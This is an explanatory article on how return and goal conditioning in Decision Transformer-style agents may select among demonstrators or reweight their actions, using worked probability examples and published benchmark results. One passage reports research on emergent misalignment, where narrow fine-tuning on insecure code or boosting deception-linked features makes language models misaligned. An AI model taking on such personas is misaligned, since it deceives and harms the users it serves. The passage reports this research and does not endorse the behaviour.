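# Return and goal conditioning as selection among demonstrators in sequence-model agents

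## Copying many demonstrators with one model

Return conditioning and goal conditioning are two ways of steering a model that has learned to act by copying. Engineers collect an archive of recorded behavior and train the model to predict, at each step, what the person or program in the recording did next. Afterwards a user asks for a result, such as a high score in a video game or a cup on a particular shelf, and the model produces the actions it predicts would go with that result. The archive usually mixes the work of many players, robot operators or earlier AI agents, some much better than others. When asked for a high score, the model might therefore pick out a good player to copy, or it might favor the moves that tend to come before high scores, whoever made them.

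Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training, the later round of training that turns it into an assistant, selects and refines one of them. A small amount of post-training could then do so much because the character was already there, which raises the question of whether anything similar exists in models that learn from actions. The question is easier to study in those models because the people who assemble a game or robot dataset can often name the source of every episode, while nobody can list the characters in a few trillion words of web text.

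If asking for a high return selects a demonstrator, a user should also expect that demonstrator's habits, blind spots and perhaps its limit on performance. The request would not bring in these traits as a set if it only favored actions that lead to high returns.

### Trajectories, policies and returns

A demonstrator here is any source of recorded behavior in the training data. It can be a person, a hand-written controller, or a reinforcement-learning agent (one that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) at one stage of its training. The same agent a million steps later may act so differently that it counts as another demonstrator.

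A trajectory is the record of one episode, such as one game or one attempt at a task. It lists the observations, actions and rewards in order. The return is the sum of the rewards, and the return-to-go is the part of that sum still to come. A player who has 20 points and will finish on 50 has a return-to-go of 30. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Every demonstrator has a policy, but the archive contains only the resulting trajectories.

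Behavior cloning is the most direct way to recover a policy from demonstrations. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each available action, and training raises the probability of the action the demonstrator took. Training doesn't use rewards, so the model copies mistakes as readily as good actions. Filtered behavior cloning trains only on the best episodes. Both methods have a well-known weakness when the model acts on its own. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes how an early mistake can lead a robot into situations that are rare in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

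Return conditioning keeps the bad episodes and labels them. During training, the model predicts each action given the return that followed. At test time, the user supplies a target return, usually a high one. Goal conditioning replaces the return with a reached state, an image or an instruction. Both are forms of offline reinforcement learning, which tries to learn a good policy from a fixed set of trajectories with no new interaction. The older approach is dynamic programming, which computes the value of an action from the value of the states it leads to, as Q-learning does.

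Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (in a language model, words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of its central operation, self-attention. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the values. An early token can therefore directly affect a much later prediction.

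The same network can be used without words. Engineers can encode observations and actions as tokens and train it to predict the next action from everything before it. If they also include the return-to-go in the sequence, they have the design of Decision Transformer, the best-known return-conditioned model. Because the model's input can include many earlier steps of an episode, it provides evidence about who is acting.

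### Selecting a demonstrator and reweighting its actions

Suppose that K demonstrators filled the archive and that nobody labeled their episodes. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and k for the demonstrator. With unlimited data and capacity, a model that learns to predict actions from histories ends up with

P(a | h) = Σₖ P(k | h) · P(a | h, k)

This is an average of the demonstrators' policies, each weighted by the probability that its demonstrator produced the history. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, note that next-step prediction of data with hidden variables amounts to Bayesian prediction, and the demonstrator's identity is such a variable. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) writes the same sum with only the current state in place of the history. The weights still change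 from state to state, because the state is itself evidence of the demonstrator's identity. Novices, for example, seldom reach the last level of a game.

Ortega and colleagues add that drawing an action from such a sum is equivalent to first drawing a value of the hidden variable and then acting as the expert would under that value, a procedure called Thompson sampling. An ideal cloned model's actions are therefore distributed exactly as if it picked a demonstrator and then copied it, whatever the network computes internally.

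Now let the user request an outcome g, which may be a return or a goal. The rules of probability give

P(a | h, g) = Σₖ P(k | h, g) · P(a | h, k, g)

The factor P(k | h, g) is demonstrator selection. It is the probability of each demonstrator once the requested outcome counts as evidence alongside the history. The factor P(a | h, k, g) is action reweighting: within one demonstrator's behavior, it favors the actions that preceded the outcome. Bayes' rule opens up both of them:

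P(k | h, g) = P(k | h) · P(g | h, k) / P(g | h)

P(a | h, k, g) = P(a | h, k) · P(g | h, k, a) / P(g | h, k)

Conditioning on an outcome gives more weight to demonstrators that reach it more often than the others do from the same point. It also gives more weight to the actions after which a given demonstrator reaches the outcome more often than it does on average.

Conditioning can select among demonstrators and reweight each one's actions. Real archives lie between two extremes in which only one of these is possible. With a single demonstrator, conditioning can only reweight. The result is the policy behind the data, multiplied by the probability of the return after each action and divided by the return's overall probability. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for return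 conditioning. At the other extreme, each demonstrator always takes the same action after a given history, so conditioning can only select among demonstrators.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues treat the whole archive as the work of a single behavior policy, which is valid because an average of policies is itself a policy. Their formula and the sum over K demonstrators give identical probabilities for every action. A network could match those probabilities by inferring which demonstrator is acting, or without representing any demonstrator.

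What counts as one demonstrator is also partly a choice. If we split the expert into "the expert on a good day" and "the expert on a bad day", some of the action reweighting becomes demonstrator selection. The algebra allows this, but "selection" then explains very little. The term is useful only when what is selected has traits that persist through an episode and appear even in situations where the requested outcome is irrelevant.

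### One decision, two demonstrators

A small example separates the two factors. An agent chooses once between a right action, which always succeeds, and a wrong action, which always fails. Half the data comes from an expert who picks the right action 90% of the time, and half from a novice who picks it 10% of the time.

Plain behavior cloning succeeds 50% of the time, the average given by 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1. More generally, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model that reproduces the average of equally weighted experts never earns a higher average reward than the best of them.

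Now suppose we ask the model for a success. Out of every 100 recorded episodes, the expert accounts for 45 successes and the novice for 5, so a recorded success comes from the expert with probability 45/50, or 90%. A model that used the request only to choose which demonstrator to copy, and then copied that demonstrator faithfully, mistakes included, would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

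The exact conditional policy does better. Among the expert's successful episodes, every one contains the right action. The same holds for the novice's. Whichever demonstrator the model has in view, action reweighting puts all the probability on the right action, and the policy succeeds 100% of the time, which neither demonstrator can do. (The perfect score depends on success being a sure sign of a right choice. In a game with dice it would not be.)

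A demonstration in the prompt has a different effect from a target return. Suppose the prompt gives no target return but shows a demonstrator making one earlier decision of the same kind correctly. The expert is again 90% likely, and the model succeeds 82% of the time on the next decision. After two correct decisions, the expert is 98.8% likely and the success rate is 89%. Further examples raise the success rate toward 90% but never past it, because such demonstrations only select which demonstrator the model copies.

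Beating its best demonstrator does not prove that a model is reweighting actions. Zhang and colleagues show that low-temperature sampling, which makes a model's likeliest actions likelier still, can also lift it above every expert in its data. In the example, a model that has seen one right choice gives the right action a probability of 82%, so it would never fail if it always took its most probable action. Zhang and colleagues also leave open another route through Bayesian weighting, where the experts' weights vary with the input. A model that follows one player in the openings and another in the endgames could outplay both.

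Over several steps, a model's behavior depends on whether it sees its own earlier choices. Suppose an agent trained by plain cloning faces two such decisions in a row, with no request. A model that sees only the current decision gets both right 25% of the time. A model that also sees its own first choice gets both right 41% of the time (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01), because a right first choice makes it more likely that the model is copying the expert, and so that the second choice will be right too. Over a whole episode, the second model acts like one demonstrator or the other rather than a blend. Ortega and colleagues warn that using the model's own actions as evidence can mislead it when the demonstrator acted on information the model lacks, because the model may treat its own guess as though it revealed that information.

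### Four tests

Since the action probabilities alone cannot show whether a network picks out demonstrators, the evidence has to come from its internals and from its behavior outside the task at hand. Four questions can be put to any such model:

1. Does the model represent the demonstrator internally?
2. Does conditioning on a return or goal change that representation?
3. Do a demonstrator's traits carry over to other tasks?
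4. Does a little training on one task shift behavior on others?

The usual tool for finding a representation is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the network's internal activity. An early success came in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), where Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network to predict how simple agents would move in a new small grid, given their movements in earlier ones. In the simplest experiment, each training population held 1,000 agents with random fixed preferences, and the network's predictions came close to those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The network condensed each agent into a short "character embedding", and agents with similar preferences had similar embeddings. But Rabinowitz and colleagues built a separate module for that embedding and fed it episodes that they knew came from a single agent, while a transformer that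 learns from a mixed archive has no such module.

Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, studied the harder case in which the model gets unlabeled episodes from many policies and the experimenters use the labels only afterwards, for probing. Their method fits a separate code to each episode. On data from a simulated hopping robot, the probe identified the policy perfectly even at twenty times the original episode scale, while models that summarized the history instead did worse as the scale grew. Kang and Narasimhan point out that such a model can use local correlations to predict actions with low error even when its summary fails to tell the policies apart, so accurate cloning does not prove that a model represents the demonstrator.

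A successful probe can also mislead. In the public robot datasets examined, the beginner, intermediate and expert agents often occupied different states, so a probe could identify the agent from its state alone. A fair test needs demonstrators who act differently in the same states.

A toy model offers a hint about the second question. The post *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of a gridworld agent*, which calls DeepMind's multi-task model Gato a "Generalist Agent Simulator" rather than an agent, describes a three-layer decision transformer trained on episodes from two versions of one agent. The task was to remember an object and walk to its match. One version chose its actions normally and supplied a third of the episodes; the other chose far more randomly and supplied the rest. When the requested return was 0.90, the model walked confidently to the correct object. When it was zero,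 the model favored moves toward the wrong object, which looks like action reweighting, since a merely random agent has no reason to head there. But its probabilities also spread out, and some fell on pointless actions such as dropping things, a sign of the noisier version and so of demonstrator selection. The author notes that the requested return gives imperfect information about which version the model is simulating, because the noisy one sometimes succeeds. This evidence is all behavioral, and a full answer would show that the model's internal representation of the demonstrator changes with the requested return.

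One test of whether a model has selected a demonstrator is whether that demonstrator's traits carry over to other tasks. If a request for collision-free driving selects a cautious driver, the caution should also appear in tasks where collisions were never at issue. Some carry-over has another explanation, since a network that has become better at spotting obstacles will drive better everywhere. Traits that do nothing for the requested outcome, such as a preference for the left-hand route, are therefore stronger evidence of selection. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports this kind of carry-over in language models. Researchers fine-tuned models (gave them further training) on two narrow categories of safety examples, and the models also behaved more safely in categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Models that learned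 from consequentialist examples also agreed more with consequentialist than with deontological beliefs, though how far the personas carried over differed between models.

The expert and the novice show why light training could have wide effects. Suppose both supplied data for tasks A and B, and each succeeded as often on B as on A. Two further examples of right choices on task A raise the probability that the expert is acting to 98.8%. If the model uses one shared estimate of who is acting, its success on task B rises from 50% to 89% without training on B. If it has no shared estimate, its success on B stays at 50%. Real training adjusts millions of weights and need not follow Bayes' rule, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the effect.

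The effect is well established in language models, where it is called emergent misalignment: fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, produces harmful behavior in unrelated areas. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that such training strengthens internal features tied to deception, sarcasm and similar traits in four open-weight models. When they adjusted single features by hand, up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers became misaligned, and the same technique brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. These interventions provide causal evidence, which a probe cannot. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes that a shift of weight between personas fully explains the effect and proposes that the fine-tuning also damages the model's handling of personas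 in general. Vetter and colleagues also found that human-written documents with relevant content did not reliably produce the effect, while synthetic question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did, so the form of the examples matters as well as what they reveal about a character.

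## Decision Transformer: asking for a target return

In 2019, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues described "upside-down" reinforcement learning, in which a network takes in the desired reward and outputs an action, whereas a conventional network takes in a possible action and predicts the reward. Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine published a similar method called reward-conditioned policies the same year. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) considered the results of Kumar's group discouraging because those results suggested that conditioning performs well only if training also gives extra weight to actions that did better than expected.

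Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped the extra weighting and changed the network. They note that the method of Kumar's group is close to a Decision Transformer that takes only the current step as input. Their model takes a window of recent steps and uses the GPT architecture. They describe the target return as a prompt that specifies which "skill" to query. This sounds much like choosing a demonstrator.

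### How the model works

Chen and colleagues rewrite each recorded episode as a sequence of triples:

(R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T)

Here sₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, and R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T. Training uses completed episodes, so the return-to-go can be computed from the recorded rewards. The network receives the last K steps as 3K tokens. It predicts aₜ at the position of sₜ, with access to R̂ₜ, sₜ and everything earlier in the window.

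Decision Transformer uses the ordinary behavior cloning loss. For a game with a fixed set of buttons, this is −log P(aₜ), which penalizes giving the recorded action a low probability. For a robot with continuous motor commands, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded commands. Neither loss favors high returns.

At test time there is no future to add up, so the user supplies R̂₁. After every step the program subtracts the reward just received:

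R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − rₜ

Suppose a user asks Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for 3,600 points. If it earns 3 on its first step, the next return token is 3,597.

When a model trained on a mixed archive can't tell two demonstrators apart, it will output something between their movements, because the average command minimizes the squared loss. A robot that tries to walk with the average of two gaits may fall over. Any clue to the demonstrator's identity therefore matters more on the robot tasks than in a game, where the model can put half its probability on each of two buttons.

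Someone also has to choose the target return. Chen and colleagues based it on expert performance for most of the robot tasks. For the Atari games Breakout and Pong, they used roughly the highest return in the data, and for Qbert and Seaquest, about five times the highest return. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the target adds a good deal of tuning when the right value is unknown. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025), which applies the method to app notifications, instead has the model predict a suitable target from the history, because a target outside the reasonable range can lead to a return very different from the one requested.

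### Filtered cloning as a test

Chen and colleagues tested whether their model was just cloning a good subset of the data. They ran behavior cloning on the best 10%, 25% and 40% of the data, ranked by episode return, and compared the scores with their model's.

Most of the robot data came from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. Its "medium" data come from one partly trained policy that scores about a third as much as the expert. The "medium-replay" data record everything an agent did while training up to that level, so they contain many stages of one learner. The "medium-expert" data combine a million steps from the medium policy with a million from an expert.

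On the medium and medium-replay data, Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, cloning the top 10% of episodes averaged 56.7, and cloning everything averaged 39.5. The near tie with filtered cloning doesn't establish that Decision Transformer selects among demonstrators, because filtering can both select demonstrators and reweight their actions. A model trained on the top 10% of episodes learns the probability of each action given that the episode ended in the top 10%, which is a form of conditioning on a coarse outcome.

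The differences between archives are more informative. The table averages scores across three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker. The scores come from Chen and colleagues, except the filtered score on medium-expert data, which Emmons and colleagues measured.

| Archive | Demonstrators | Cloning everything | Cloning the top 10% | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | One policy | 61.4 | 62.5 | 61.4 |
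| Medium-replay | Many stages of one agent | 22.9 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Medium-expert | Two policies | 58.7 | 104.3 | 100.8 |

Return conditioning gained nothing over plain cloning when the data came from a single demonstrator, but it gained about 40 points when the data came from several. Demonstrator selection would produce this pattern, but so would action reweighting if one policy's returns vary too little for the model to learn from them. The table is therefore evidence for selection, but not conclusive.

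The gap between Decision Transformer and plain cloning also depends on how well the cloning is tuned. Emmons and colleagues tuned it more thoroughly, and its score on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data rose from 4.3 to 36.6, the same as Decision Transformer's. Over all three robots, their plain cloning still trailed Decision Transformer by 35 points on medium-replay data and by less than 5 on medium data.

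The results on Atari were different. The archive there was a 1% sample of one agent's experience over its whole training, or 500,000 steps per game. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 in Breakout, against 28.5 for cloning the top 10%. In Pong the scores were 106.1 and 2.5. The likely cause is a shortage of data, since the top 10% holds only 50,000 steps, and cloning the whole sample scored 138.9 in Breakout and 85.2 in Pong. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model uses every trajectory to generalize, even those far from the requested return. For example, a network can still learn how the ball moves from a weak player's games. Decision Transformer therefore learns from poor episodes as well as good ones, though it might still select a demonstrator after learning from all of them.

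Later work has mostly confirmed the tie on robot tasks. Emmons and colleagues found that filtered cloning averaged 56.2 across twelve D4RL datasets and Decision Transformer averaged 57.0. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) moved each episode's whole reward to its last step. Filtered cloning then won on seven of nine datasets, using half the parameters and a third of the training time. It averaged 78.2 to Decision Transformer's 75.4, a gap well inside the error margins of about 6 points. Omori and colleagues reason that when the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go only marks which training trajectories are good, so the two methods should learn similar policies. When they trained Decision Transformer on the filtered data alone, its average fell to 72.9, so it may have been learning something from the poor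 episodes.

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, ran a cleaner comparison on simulated robot arms. They trained the same transformer with and without the return token and showed it only the current step, so it could not use history. On data from several training stages of a reinforcement-learning agent, which included failed episodes, the return token raised success from 78% to 96% at lifting a cube and from 49% to 93% at moving a can. On data from human operators of varying skill, the token made almost no difference, with success rates of 93% against 95% for the can and 19% against 21% for a harder assembly task.

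Bayes' rule explains the contrast. The human operators differed in skill (demonstrations from the better ones took about 133 steps and those from the worst about 269), but their recorded returns were all the same. If every demonstrator always reaches the requested outcome, P(g | h, k) equals 1 for each of them, and the request affects neither demonstrator selection nor action reweighting. A target return can only distinguish demonstrators whose returns differ, though a request for a quick success might have separated these operators.

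### An archive with two policies

Selection is easiest to look for in the medium-expert data, which come from only two demonstrators. Emmons and colleagues did this with their own model, a small network without a transformer. Its inputs are the current observation and the average reward the user wants over the remaining steps, with no history. They trained it on Walker's medium-expert data, asked for a range of returns and plotted the returns it achieved.

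The achieved returns fell at two levels, those of the medium policy and the expert, and the model could not interpolate between them. Requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. Emmons and colleagues conclude that the model was in effect imitating a subset of the demonstrations without an explicit filter.

This is the best behavioral evidence for demonstrator selection in this family of models. If the target return had mainly reweighted actions within each policy, raising it slightly should have made the walking slightly better. Instead, the model switched abruptly from one demonstrator's level of performance to the other's. The switch is abrupt partly because the returns in the archive cluster around two values. Almost no examples have returns between them, so the exact conditional policy is nearly undefined there, and the network falls back on one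 of the two policies it learned. The plot shows only returns, so it does not establish that the model also reproduced the chosen policy's traits that are unrelated to speed.

### Key-to-Door: an archive with one demonstrator

Key-to-Door is a small grid world with three rooms. The first holds a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door, but only if it has picked up the key. Chen and colleagues built their training datasets entirely from random actions. An agent acting at random succeeds 3.1% of the time.

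| Method | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning (dynamic programming) | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Cloning successful episodes only | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for success | 71.8% | 94.6% |

One demonstrator produced every episode, so there are no others to select. An agent that copied it faithfully would succeed about 3% of the time, which is roughly what plain cloning achieved. Decision Transformer's increase to 94.6% must therefore come from action reweighting.

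In the first room, the demonstrator makes every move with equal probability. Success is more likely after moves toward the key, so conditioning on success makes those moves more probable. The same correction applies at every later step. If the rooms behave predictably, an agent that applies it exactly will always succeed, because it reproduces the distribution of successful episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the model had only about 31 successes to learn from, which probably explains why it did not always succeed.

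Treating the random agent's lucky episodes as the work of a separate demonstrator would not help, because each random move is independent of the last and so there is no persistent trait for the model to infer.

In a variant of the experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model that also predicts the return. Its estimate of success changed during the episode, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. The model had therefore learned something close to P(g | h), the quantity required for the reweighting. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network uses, but here they are consistent with the model's behavior.

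The Key-to-Door results also confirm that filtered cloning does not test selection alone, because cloning the successful episodes did as well as Decision Transformer on a dataset where selection among demonstrators was impossible.

In a second example with a single random demonstrator, the model learned from 1,000 random walks on a 20-node graph and then found routes to a goal that were nearly as short as possible. About 16% of its routes were new combinations of pieces from different walks. In both examples, an action taken in a given state always has the same result. When luck affects the return, an action can precede success without causing it, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that return conditioning fails in such cases.

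### Does the history reveal who is playing?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the window of past steps matters on Atari. When they cut it to a single step, Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5 and Breakout from 267.5 to 73.9. In principle the window shouldn't matter much in these games, because each observation already stacks several frames and so shows which way the ball is moving. They suggest that when the training data come from many policies, the context may let the transformer identify which policy generated the actions.

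Decision Transformer's plain behavior-cloning baseline for Atari used the same transformer and window but no return tokens. It can be compared with the single-step model to see whether the return tokens or the earlier steps in the window help more.

| Game | History and target return | History only | Target return only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 73.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
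| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.6 |

In all four games, the history improved performance more than the target return did. This fits the idea that the model infers a player from the context window and then keeps imitating that player, as the cloned model with a memory did in the two-decision example.

Other explanations also fit. Four frames may not show everything that matters in a game, and a model given its last few moves can finish a maneuver it has started. The difference may also come from training. Each training sequence gives the network 50 actions to predict with a 50-step window, but only one with a single-step window. Unless the experimenters compensated, the single-step model had far fewer predictions to learn from for the same number of training sequences.

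Bhargava and colleagues repeated the test on both benchmarks. A longer window helped on Atari, where 64 steps gave the best results, but not on D4RL. Several D4RL datasets also mix policies, so if the window helps by identifying the policy, it should help there too. The hypothesis could still be right if a single observation is enough to identify a D4RL policy. For example, an observation of a robot in full stride probably doesn't come from an unskilled policy. Bhargava and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, some of which may need more memory than others.

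*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) narrows down which part of the window could help. Successive return tokens differ only by the reward received between them, and past rewards add nothing to what the observations and actions already reveal about the state of the task, so the earlier return tokens are redundant. Any benefit of a long window should therefore come from the earlier observations and actions, which is also where evidence of the player's identity would be. The ablations don't include a direct test of whether the model uses that evidence, which would give it a beginner's recent moves in a situation that experts also reach and check whether it starts to play like a beginner.

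### How closely the model follows the target

If the target return selects or reweights anything, changing it should change the result. Chen and colleagues varied it over a wide range and found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried. The two returns matched almost perfectly in Pong and with the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah and Walker. These datasets contain many stages of training, so a smooth response could mean that each target selects a stage with about the right level of skill, but it could equally come from reweighting.

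In Seaquest the model sometimes achieved a higher return than the best episode in its data. Copying the best demonstrator would not normally do this, since a player's average return is lower than the return from its best game. The model may have combined the strengths of different stages or avoided the slips that each stage made. The archive comes from games with "sticky actions", in which the console sometimes repeats the previous move. Bhargava and colleagues later switched these off for testing, and if Chen and colleagues did the same, the easier test could also have contributed.

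Later studies have found a much weaker response to the target return. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conditioned several models on returns higher than the best in their data. The performance of the *RvS* network often collapsed, while Decision Transformer's stayed about the same. They suspected that Decision Transformer was steady because its attention layers could ignore the return tokens, so they built a variant that fuses each return with the observation in a single token. The variant's returns followed the target closely within the range of the data but deteriorated quickly beyond it. Decision Transformer's good scores with targets five times the best return in the data may therefore be partly due to its weak response to such targets.

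In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found a similar insensitivity within the range of the data. They trained Decision Transformer on a simulated four-legged robot and tracked the return-to-go through each episode. The return-to-go should end at zero if the robot earns exactly the requested return, but it ended far below zero for every target, so the robot earned much more than requested. In the model's first layer, almost all the attention went to the observations and very little to the returns. A redesigned network that processes the returns separately cut the average error by 54.9% on robot tasks and 34.4% on Atari.

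The results that conflict most with the 2021 plots are from Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*. They requested returns across the whole D4RL scale and found that the achieved return barely changed on HalfCheetah, one of the tasks where Chen and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect match. The range of requests may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can't be expected to achieve a return far from any in its training data.

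Their error figures allow a rough check on selection. If requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always achieves the same return, regardless of the request, has a root-mean-square error of at least 28.9. On HalfCheetah, Decision Transformer's error was 29.2 with the medium data and 30.9 with the medium-replay data, about what an unresponsive model would produce. With the medium-expert data it was 19.8, so the request had an effect there. A model that could only copy the medium policy, at about 43 points, or the expert, at about 93, and always picked the one nearer the request would have an error of 19.2. The medium-expert result is thus close to that of a pure selector with two demonstrators. The medium-replay data also offers a choice of demonstrators, but the model did not use it.

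The other two robots, Hopper and Walker, don't fit this picture. On Walker's medium-expert data, with levels of about 75 and 108, a pure selector would have an error of about 38, but Decision Transformer's was 18.9. On Hopper's medium data, which came from a single policy, its error was 16.1, well below the 28.9 of an unresponsive model, so the request was changing the behavior even without a second demonstrator to select. A plausible reason is that Hopper and Walker can fall, which ends the episode, while HalfCheetah always runs for the full time. A single policy that sometimes falls early and sometimes late produces a wide range of returns, and reweighting can then favor the actions that led to a low one.

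The formula for demonstrator selection suggests why a request might have so little effect once an episode is under way. The request multiplies P(k | h), which a long history can push close to 0 or 1. In the expert and novice example, the expert is only 1.2% likely after two wrong choices, and a request for success raises this to 10%. A model given its last 20 steps has plenty of evidence about which demonstrator it has been copying, so the target may influence selection mainly in the first few moves. None of these studies tested this by changing the target mid-episode.

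Yang and Zhang's remedy borrows from dynamic programming. They train a second network to estimate the value of each action and penalize the model whenever a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, this cut the error from 19.8 to 1.2, and the robot ran faster as the target rose. So the robot could achieve returns between the two policies' levels, and the network could learn to produce them. Plain return conditioning had little data to learn them from, because neither demonstrator ran at those speeds.

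## A gambling task: when high returns come from luck

In Key-to-Door, an agent that repeats the moves of a successful episode will succeed again, because each move always has the same result. On a slot machine, repeating a winning play can lose. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba designed a small gambling task for *You Can't Count on Luck* in which a return-conditioned model loses money on average, even though one of the three available actions always pays 1.

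### Asking for a return of 1

The agent chooses once between a safe payment of 1 and two slot machines. The first machine pays 1 half the time and costs 6 the other half, for an average loss of 2.5. The second never pays exactly 1, so it is ruled out when the user requests a return of 1. The training data comes from an agent that picks each of the three options a third of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the conditioned model plays the first machine:

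P(first machine | return of 1) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The model takes the safe payment the other two-thirds of the time. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or −0.17.

Conditioning on a return of 1 discards the losing plays, which returned −6, so the machine always pays out in the episodes that remain. Paster and colleagues say that this gives the agent an unrealistic view of how its environment behaves. The agent chooses the machine as if choosing it made it pay out.

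More data does not help, because the calculation does not depend on the number of episodes. A larger dataset only brings the model's estimate closer to one third, which is the wrong answer. Paster and colleagues trained a return-conditioned agent on varying amounts of data and found that more data did not improve its performance.

A higher target return can lower the average more. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a sure 10 points and a 1% chance of 100. A model asked for 100 always gambles and earns 1 point on average. Plain behavior cloning would average 5.5 if the two actions were equally common in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general rule: conditioning on a high return favors actions whose returns have a high upper tail, which are not always the actions with the highest average return.

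### The lucky demonstrator and the best one

So far, conditioning has reweighted the actions of a single random agent. Now suppose the data come equally from three demonstrators, each of whom sticks to one action, so that conditioning can only select among them. The numbers stay the same. When conditioned on a return of 1, the model copies the safe player two-thirds of the time and the first machine's player one-third of the time. In the choice between 10 and 100 points, conditioning on 100 always selects the gambler, although the cautious player scores ten times as much on average.

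Selecting demonstrators by return doesn't protect a model from luck, because a poor demonstrator with erratic results can reach a high return more often than a good, steady one.

Longer episodes can help if the demonstrators are consistent. Suppose there are only two demonstrators, the safe player and the gambler who plays the first machine, and each plays ten rounds per episode. The safe player always finishes on 10. The gambler does so only by winning ten times in a row, which happens once in 1,024 episodes, so a request for 10 selects the gambler about 0.1% of the time. If instead a single demonstrator had chosen randomly between the two actions in every round, the same request would make the model gamble in a third of its rounds, and it would finish all ten without a loss only 16% of the time.

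The protection depends on the model seeing its earlier choices. By the last round, a model that can see its nine safe choices can infer which player it is copying. A model that sees only the current round and its return-to-go has less evidence as the episode runs out. In the last round it is conditioned on a return of 1 from a single play, and it again gambles a third of the time.

### How much chance return conditioning can tolerate

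Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target. In words, the shortfall is small if the environment is nearly free of chance and the requested return is common in the data. In symbols:

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here f(s₁) is the return requested in the starting state s₁, and J(π_f) is the average return of the resulting policy. H is the number of steps in an episode, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The environment must be nearly deterministic, and ε is the largest probability, over all states and actions, that the next state or the reward departs from a fixed rule. The return coverage α is the smallest probability, over all starting states, that an episode in the data achieves the requested return. The theorem also requires the requested return to fall after each step by the reward received, as it does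 in Decision Transformer. It assumes unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly.

The ratio ε/α indicates how much of the success in the data could be due to luck. If 10% of episodes reach the target and chance affects 0.1% of steps, most successes result from the actions taken. If only one episode in a thousand reaches the target at the same rate of chance, luck could explain every success. The factor H² arises because chance can affect any of H steps and reduce the return by up to H points.

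In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100, or 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one episode in a thousand reaches the target (α = 0.001), the bound rises to about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 10. When ε is zero and the data contains the requested return, there is no shortfall. A model asked for the best achievable return then acts optimally, even if the starting state is random.

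The D4RL tasks that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested on have deterministic dynamics, so good scores on them are weak evidence of how well a method handles luck.

The paper gives examples that come within a constant factor of this bound, so the bound is less pessimistic than it may look. In the simplest, the only action returns 1 with probability ε, and asking for 1 can't change that probability. In the next, one action always returns 1 − ε and the other returns 1 with probability ε. Asking for 1 selects the second action every time, as in the choice between 10 and 100 points, but here the user can fix the policy by asking for 1 − ε.

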